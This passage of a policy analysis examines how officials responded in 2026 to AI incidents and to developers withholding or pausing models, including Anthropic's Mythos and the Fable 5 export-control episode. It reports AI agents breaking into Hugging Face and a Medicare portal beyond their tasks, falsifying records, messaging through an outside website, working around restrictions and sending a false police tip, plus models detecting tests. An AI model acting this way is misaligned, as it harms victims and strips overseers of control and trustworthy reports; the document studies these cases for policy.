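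The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, gave a fuller official reading. It said the break-in happened during testing and stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off the normal safeguards. It advised organisations to give agents as few permissions as possible and to keep people in charge of high-impact decisions. It warned them not to assume that AI agents will always behave as intended, but it also called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting them. This reading is close to the engineering label and gives a developer no reason to stop training.

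Two former NSA cybersecurity directors were more alarmed. Rob Joyce called the Hugging Face breach the most consequential hack since the Morris Worm of 1988, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026). Dave Luber warned that advanced AI may put sophisticated attacks within reach of more people, Executive Gov reported. Luber's concern is a reason to keep a model from the public, but not necessarily to stop building it.

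The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be hard to prosecute as a computer crime. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told the same outlet that only the first company this happened to could say it had not known its agents might do it. If courts agree, each incident will make the next one easier to prosecute, which would give developers a legal reason to pause after an incident, but also a reason to keep quiet about it.

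State governments pursued OpenAI for negligence. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading a coalition of 15 states and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

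The coalition also asked for a limited pause. In its letter, it demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to the hack and left it to the company to show when it could resume, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). So officials who blame a company can still want it to stop, though this demand covered only one company and one kind of internal use. A developer that had already stopped such testing would have found the letter easier to answer.

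### The Australian Medicare portal

In an earlier incident in Australia, on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The Hugging Face agents might be excused because OpenAI had told them to hack and they merely chose the wrong target, but that excuse does not cover this agent, which was doing research.

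Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the Australian government learned of the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, using an address for public tip-offs, and staff saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. When the Australian Signals Directorate published its fairly calm assessment of the Hugging Face case in July, the government did not know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into one of its systems.

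Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), calling the intrusion "a new kind of cyber incident". ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that the company disclosed a hack of a second Australian agency days later. Ministers said much more once the victim was their own government, but neither the taskforce, the review nor the proposed law is a pause.

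### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, the Israeli start-up Irregular managed the faulty tests, which involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

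In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, as well as identifying a configuration error. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, whereas the OpenAI agents had tried to falsify their records. On this account, the configuration error let the models out and their recklessness caused the damage, so an official can cite Anthropic to describe the incidents as either poor engineering or misalignment.

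Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's own use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

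In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. According to Fortune and the Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police used none of the three labels. Albanese had also pointed out that his government heard about the Medicare breach almost three months late. A developer that pauses and tells the affected agency on the same day would at least avoid this complaint. However, holding back Anthropic's most capable model would not have prevented the Philadelphia incident, because Haiku is the company's line of small, cheap models.

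### What security services have said about autonomous AI

In October 2025, MI5's Ken McCallum raised autonomous AI as a possible future threat in itself, separate from the spies and terrorists who might use it. That risk looked less remote nine months later. His statement remains useful to a developer that wants to pause because it makes this distinction.

In a joint statement, the heads of the American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned about the effect of advanced AI on cyber threats: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to Gizmodo, the signatories included the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and the acting director of CISA. They were describing faster and more sophisticated attacks by people using AI, not AI systems that escape their operators.

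In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AISI reports testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for misalignment. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The Anthropic incidents point to the opposite danger, since those models acted recklessly after discounting signs that their targets were real. When a model suspects a test, an agency cannot be sure whether the suspicion will make the model more careful or less.

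### A capability that nobody can direct

A pause prompted by loss of control should be harder to criticize for throwing away an advantage than a pause prompted by any other finding. A model that hacks well is useful to an intelligence agency, but no state can use a system it cannot direct, and a rival that builds the same system will have the same problem. In the earlier inequality, c (the value of a month's lead) should therefore be small when the lead is in a system that cannot be used.

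The Hugging Face agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and reached cloud credentials inside OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also used an outside website as a message board. These incidents look much like insider leaks to a counterintelligence officer. An agency that worries about China stealing a developer's weights should also worry about an AI agent that breaks into the developer's own network, and it has the same reason to accept a pause for repairs.

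The weakness in this argument is that control comes in degrees. The OpenAI agents were very good at hacking but poor at staying within their task. Sources told Bloomberg that the agents did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure dropped more than a hundredfold. An intelligence agency could conclude that it wants the same model with tighter controls. In that case, the lead would still be worth something, and c would not be close to zero.

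How much control a government needs over an AI agent depends on the agent's job. A spy agency might accept an agent that occasionally strays into the wrong foreign network, but a commander could not accept a drone that occasionally acts outside its limits. The commander therefore has more reason to welcome a pause, even if both have read the same report.

### Reasons officials may not be persuaded

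It is hard to verify why an AI system misbehaved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of their inquiry, supplied the data and could remove non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. A government that waited for such an investigation before judging a pause might get the results after the pause had ended.

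The agents' actions are easier to establish because the victim of a break-in has its own records. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in its analysis, so an official who distrusted OpenAI did not have to rely on OpenAI's account to know that something had happened.

The harm has also been limited. Nobody died, the police filed the false tip as spam, and the Medicare agent does not appear to have seen anyone's medical records. An official could fairly say that ordinary criminals do more harm every week. David Weston, who is responsible for AI agent security at Microsoft, said that the answer to attacks like the one on Hugging Face is still basic security practices (Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026)). The reply is that the harm was small partly because the agents were pursuing a test score, and the same skills used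 for another goal could have done much more damage.

Officials can also blame the incident on one company, OpenAI. The company says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that system was not running on these tests. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. In Scimex (2026), one expert warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for companies to avoid responsibility.

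Anthropic, Meta and Google had break-ins of their own, so it is difficult to argue that the problem was only OpenAI's. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien say in their policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that any frontier company could have had a similar incident. If the problem is general, a unilateral pause removes little of the danger, and the sensible remedy is a rule for every company. If the problem comes from one company's training, that company's pause removes much of the danger, but officials will give it little credit because they will regard the pause as the least it could do.

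### What incidents can establish

One break-in is enough to prove that agents can organise an attack nobody ordered, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs and found few intrusions, so the rate per run must be tiny, but even a tiny rate matters at that scale. At an invented rate of one intrusion per 100 million runs, three billion runs would produce 30 intrusions, and ten times as many runs would produce 300 even if the models got no worse. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to calculate the real rate.

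The known cases are also a biased sample, because they depend on companies searching their records and publishing what they find. Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires developers to report incidents involving internal models, and that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law. The White House's review framework has no process for public reporting either, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that searches thoroughly and publishes everything will look more dangerous than one that never checks. For the same reason, a small number of known Chinese incidents would not show that Chinese agents behave better.

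Most of these incidents happened in tests with weakened safeguards, so they are poor evidence about the products customers use. They are better evidence about what happens inside AI companies, where the most capable models are put to work before anyone outside has seen them. They therefore support a pause on internal use more strongly than a pause on release.

These incidents provide the least evidence about how a government would treat a developer that stopped in time. When OpenAI paused its training, the FBI already knew about the attack and Hugging Face had announced it publicly. If a company stops because of something in its own logs, before any agent has got out, there will be no victim to confirm its account.

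## How Washington handled models held back from release in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its own test results, not because the model had harmed anyone. Officials had to judge a company's warning about its own product, which is the situation the backlash thesis describes. By July the government had also forced Anthropic to take two newer models offline and asked OpenAI to delay a launch. The same officials dealt with similar models within weeks of each other, sometimes when the company wanted the delay and sometimes when only the government did. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment in the record, though a poor one.

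### Reactions to the withholding of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to give the software industry time to prepare for a model that had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 40 technology companies were to have access at first. By early June the number was about 200, according to Wingrove and Metz in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile kept developing models and had a successor ready within about two months.

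The company had briefed senior officials before the announcement. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Their warning repeated the developer's own safety finding. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and called it appropriate. Canada's finance ministry and central bank also discussed the model with bank executives that week.

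David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run AI policy at the White House, was harder to convince. He had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told people to take Mythos seriously and said of cyber risk, "I actually would give them credit in this case". But he also wrote that more and more people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf", as quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

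Some officials resented the announcement. One accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said the company was successfully using Mythos to find friends in the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). That complaint was about publicity and influence. In the press reports from those first two weeks, no official complains that Anthropic had given ground to China by keeping the model off the market, which is the complaint one would expect under the backlash thesis.

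Many agencies wanted to use Mythos. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few weeks earlier, but civilian departments were asking the White House budget office whether they could use the model anyway. The Energy Department, which looks after the electric grid, and the Treasury, which looks after the financial system, could both use it to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable. On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and was seeking wider access to the model for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the blacklisting.

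The White House then asked for a stricter pause than the one Anthropic had chosen. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, report that officials objected when the company proposed giving the model to roughly 70 companies and organisations. There was a security case for objecting, because a few unauthorised users in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. But the government was also protecting its own access, as officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's use. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

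Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had said in April that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that Chinese open-weight models would follow in a year to a year and a half. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon confirmed the first prediction. The danger no longer came from one company, and by early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models, although President Trump's administration had spent its first year dismantling the previous administration's safety measures. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* names Mythos as the first model to cause panic in the White House.

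### Executive Order 14409

In May, Trump refused to sign a draft order that contained a 90-day government review. Sacks was among those who persuaded him that the review would help Chinese competitors, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days and made it voluntary. It is unclear which change mattered more to him. The argument about China shortened the delay the government was prepared to ask for, but did not persuade the president to drop it entirely.

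The White House text sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, with other agencies, build classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it and so counts as a covered frontier model. The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon.
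3. A developer may ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether it will be covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

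The order's 30-day period comes before trusted partners get the model, and the public gets it after them, though people often describe this as a 30-day review before release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that cooperates fully could delay public release for much longer than a month.

The classification is less voluntary than the rest. A developer can decline to hand over a model early, but it cannot stop the NSA from assessing it, and officials share their assessment only "as appropriate", as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company has no choice about the label. Because the tests are secret, a company might never learn why the government thinks its model is dangerous.

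The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This matters to the case for a delay because keeping a hacking model from the public for a month does little good if nobody fixes flaws in that time. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. The Service also saw gaps in the review, which would fail if big developers stayed out, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or the time was too short to find the risks.

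Three days later, on 6 June according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It pushed the security agencies to adopt AI faster and test it rigorously, and it let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare connects this clause with Anthropic's attempt to limit military use of its models. An unfriendly official might use it against a supplier that kept withdrawing models on safety grounds. But a single pause would hardly count as repeated action, and officials would have to argue that caution went against a policy that itself requires reliable and controllable systems.

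### The order to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for invited organisations. A person close to the company said the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

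Then Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found what it considered a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

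Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, whether in Beijing, in London or on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night to say the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

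Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Commerce had never written one this broad. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation for cases where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

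Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal difficulties. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009 it had issued three opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code, and nearly all customers use Anthropic's models remotely. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The letter also covered every foreigner, whereas the military intelligence rule names particular countries.

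One customer with staff in Canada sued. Members of Congress sent a letter asking what facts supported the claim about military intelligence and whether Commerce had followed the process the statute requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

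The directive is, strictly speaking, compatible with the executive order issued ten days earlier, though it seems at odds with the order's statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. That statement limits only what the order's own section on frontier models authorises, and elsewhere the order preserves every department's existing legal powers. The order therefore did not promise developers that the government would refrain from using those powers.

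#### Why officials acted

Officials gave several overlapping reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. An official told Axios that a reported jailbreak had alarmed the administration, and that the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* also reported concern that a group linked to China had got into Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that officials had warned Amodei about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to pull the model.

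Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. According to a US official, the government ran its own tests, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

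It is clearer why officials were angry. "They screwed us", an administration official told Axios, complaining that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had distributed the model anyway. Another spoke of the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By their account, the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had refused. This is the opposite of the backlash thesis, because the company got into trouble for going ahead. The earlier feud with the Pentagon probably made officials readier to act, and Anthropic insists that it had explicit permission to launch, but the officials still said they had wanted a pause.

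Kahn reported a different lesson from Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should not be surprised when a government believes it. This is a drawback of announcing a safety finding. Anthropic said publicly in April how dangerous its model was, and in June that description made it easier for officials to call the next one a matter of national security.

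#### How the halt ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them their changes were not good enough, so the engineers made more. On 26 June Lutnick gave "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American institutions in all, access to Mythos 5 again, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it too. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to change the terms. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The models returned the next day.

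Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to lift the controls to new safeguards. Bloomberg could not find out what Anthropic had to do to get the first restrictions lifted, so another developer would struggle to know what the government would require next time. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the episode left it unclear who should make such a decision and what evidence should trigger it. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair procedure. Amodei had himself argued earlier in June that the government should have the power to block or reverse a release when outside assessments found unacceptable risks.

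The letter of 12 June also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, so it was in part a pause in internal use. It did not stop the company's American staff from working with the two models or training new ones.

Allied governments had little reason to welcome this. The letter treated British customers like Chinese ones, which Dean Ball, a former adviser in the administration, called "cartoonish". At the G7 summit that month, American allies called for global cooperation on safety standards. In early July, it was unclear when they would regain access to the models.

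### Customer approval for GPT-5.6

The handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is in some ways better evidence, because the administration had no feud with OpenAI. News broke on 25 June that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to give the model only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

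OpenAI agreed. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said it preferred not to release models this way and expected a broad launch within weeks.

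The White House was asking OpenAI for more caution than the company's own policy required. The strongest version of the model, Sol, stayed below the level of cyber capability that the policy classes as critical. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

The restrictions lasted about twelve days. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had lifted them, although a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed one. The official was legally right, since nobody had issued an order. But the request would have been hard to refuse, because OpenAI received it while Anthropic's best models were offline for declining a similar one.

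The arrangement looks a lot like Project Glasswing, with a small group of trusted organisations getting the model before the public. One company chose this approach for itself in April, and by the end of June the government had written trusted partners into an executive order and was asking a competitor to do the same. If imitation counts as approval, this is the strongest official approval any developer's pause has received, though nobody at the White House seems to have described it as approval.

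OpenAI understood the staggered launch as a stopgap until agencies had built the review that the June order called for. The agencies finished the review framework in August, but the administration did not publish it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials called in executives from the largest developers that month and told them the reviews would check whether new models could help anyone make biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons.

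The biological check was an addition to the order, which had covered only cyber capability. The newspaper's account does not include loss of control among the dangers, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The full text may cover it, but if not, a developer that paused because it could not control its model would be reporting a problem that the government's review was not designed to look for. The reviews also exempt open models, including many Chinese ones, and an executive who attended a briefing complained that these can be just as dangerous.

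### The NSA's case for keeping Mythos

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" arose from the company's limits on military use, not from a pause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to those limits by saying that Raytheon does not tell the armed forces where to aim its missiles. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, while a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals ruling has some bearing on pauses, because a military that fears a supplier's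 power to alter its models will also fear its power to withdraw one that soldiers already rely on.

The ban would have deprived the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, of Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that losing the model would make it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping this work would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The NSA kept the model on what officials called an experimental basis and used it to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons".

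The former official was talking about the Pentagon's ban, so it would be wrong to quote the remark as a judgment on safety pauses. The NSA had Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept it from the public. The remark would apply to a pause that took a model away from the agency, for example if a developer decided a system was too dangerous for anyone to run.

An agency can consistently want to use a model itself and want its public release delayed. Spies can exploit a flaw in widely used software until someone repairs it. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program that both American hospitals and a foreign ministry use. If only the NSA has the model, it can have the most dangerous flaws repaired and keep a few for its own use. If every software company has it, they will repair most of the flaws, which will also make the foreign ministry safer. The hospitals would prefer the second outcome,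 and CISA presumably would too, which is one reason not to treat "the security agencies" as a single body with one opinion.

The official who wanted Mythos 5 locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems was asking for a head start over attackers. The 30-day period in the executive order also gives the government a head start, since it sees a covered model before the trusted partners do. In April, officials also did not want to share Anthropic's computers with another 70 organisations.

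The inequality in the second section assumes that c, a government's loss from a pause, is positive. For the NSA, c may be negative when only release is paused, because the agency benefits each month that it has the model and foreign governments do not. It would then favour the delay even if it thought the safety finding was nonsense, so its support would be poor evidence that it shares the developer's worry.

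This support is also temporary. American experts estimate that China's most advanced models are at most six months behind, so the NSA's advantage from any one model will not last long. The agency will then need a better model, which it can get only if developers keep training.

### From delayed releases to a halt in training

All the models in these cases were finished, and the government's demands concerned who could use them. No reporting on these cases describes an official asking Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training. The executive order praises the industry for moving fast and declines to authorise licensing for either the development or the release of models. The memorandum that followed calls for the security agencies to have the most advanced models available. If the president thought a 90-day review of a finished model would give China an advantage, he would presumably think a 90-day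 halt in training was worse, since a developer can keep working on its next model during a review.

A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the government would react to a training pause as it did to Mythos Preview. In April the government got a warning it could pass on to the banks and a tool it wanted, and it lost almost nothing. A company that stopped training would give the government a warning but no new tool.

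In the 66 days between the Mythos announcement and Lutnick's letter, an administration that disliked regulating AI went from doing very little to shutting down a commercial product. Officials who changed their minds that quickly about release might also change them about training after a sufficiently frightening finding. That finding would probably have to concern something other than hacking. Hacking was the issue in all three cases, and Mythos's skill at it made the NSA want to keep the model. None of the cases shows how officials would respond to a company that said it could not control its model.

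The cases show that a government committed to winning an AI race can accept a delay, ask for one and impose one. One clear example refutes the claim that such a government will always side with whoever keeps going, but estimating how often officials would welcome a pause takes many more. Suppose we count Mythos Preview, the June directive and GPT-5.6 as three cases in which officials favoured holding a model back. If officials favoured delay only 37% of the time, three out of three would still happen about once in 20 tries (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because the cases were not independent. The same people handled all of them, and in June they were reacting partly to what they had learned in April.

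Only the first case was a developer's own decision to pause. The others show what officials do when they want a delay and the company does not, which is relevant but is not the subject of the backlash thesis. Much of the detail comes from unnamed officials and company sources, each with a reason to make the other side look unreasonable. The whole episode also took place under one administration, which was arguing with one of the two companies throughout. A Chinese or French government might treat a national champion quite differently.

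Anthropic also made its pause easy for officials to welcome by briefing them in advance and being willing to negotiate access for agencies within days. If it had refused to let the NSA use the model, on the grounds that nobody should, the phrase "unilateral disarmament" might have come up much sooner.

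## How officials answered the 2026 calls to slow down

The delays that officials wanted in June applied to finished models. During the rest of the year, AI developers and their employees asked Washington for slower development across the whole industry. The public replies were mostly hostile, and officials often gave the reason the backlash thesis predicts, that China would gain.

### What the developers asked for

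In June, Anthropic said that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in the lead. The requests that followed were therefore for government help. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

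In early September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic, wrote that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. He warned that unless researchers slowed down, AI agents working together might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call that weekend, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it.

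To keep America ahead of China, Amodei's essay also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese labs. He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Yet he also wrote that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

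In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This pause in internal use would be limited, since staff could keep using older tools.

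On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

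perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave four words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if it were choosing each time among 2.8 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure appeals to governments because an inspector could calculate it from a fixed set of texts. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push labs towards reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a rival could respect a perplexity limit and still pull ahead.

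All these proposals were for rules or agreements covering several developers. By early December, no leading developer had stopped frontier development on its own. The closest case was OpenAI's training pause in July, which followed a break-in by its own agents. Officials who rejected the calls were responding to a slowdown of the whole American industry, so their answers are only indirect evidence of how they would treat one company that stopped.

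### The replies from the Pentagon and the White House

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied to Coxon on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. At a defence industry conference in Washington, he said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He said all these fears had come together in "one well-written tweet". Claims Journal reports that he expected the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government to deal with the potential harms. He does not mention China in the reported remarks on Coxon's warning. He thought the danger was exaggerated, so a deal with Beijing would not change his mind.

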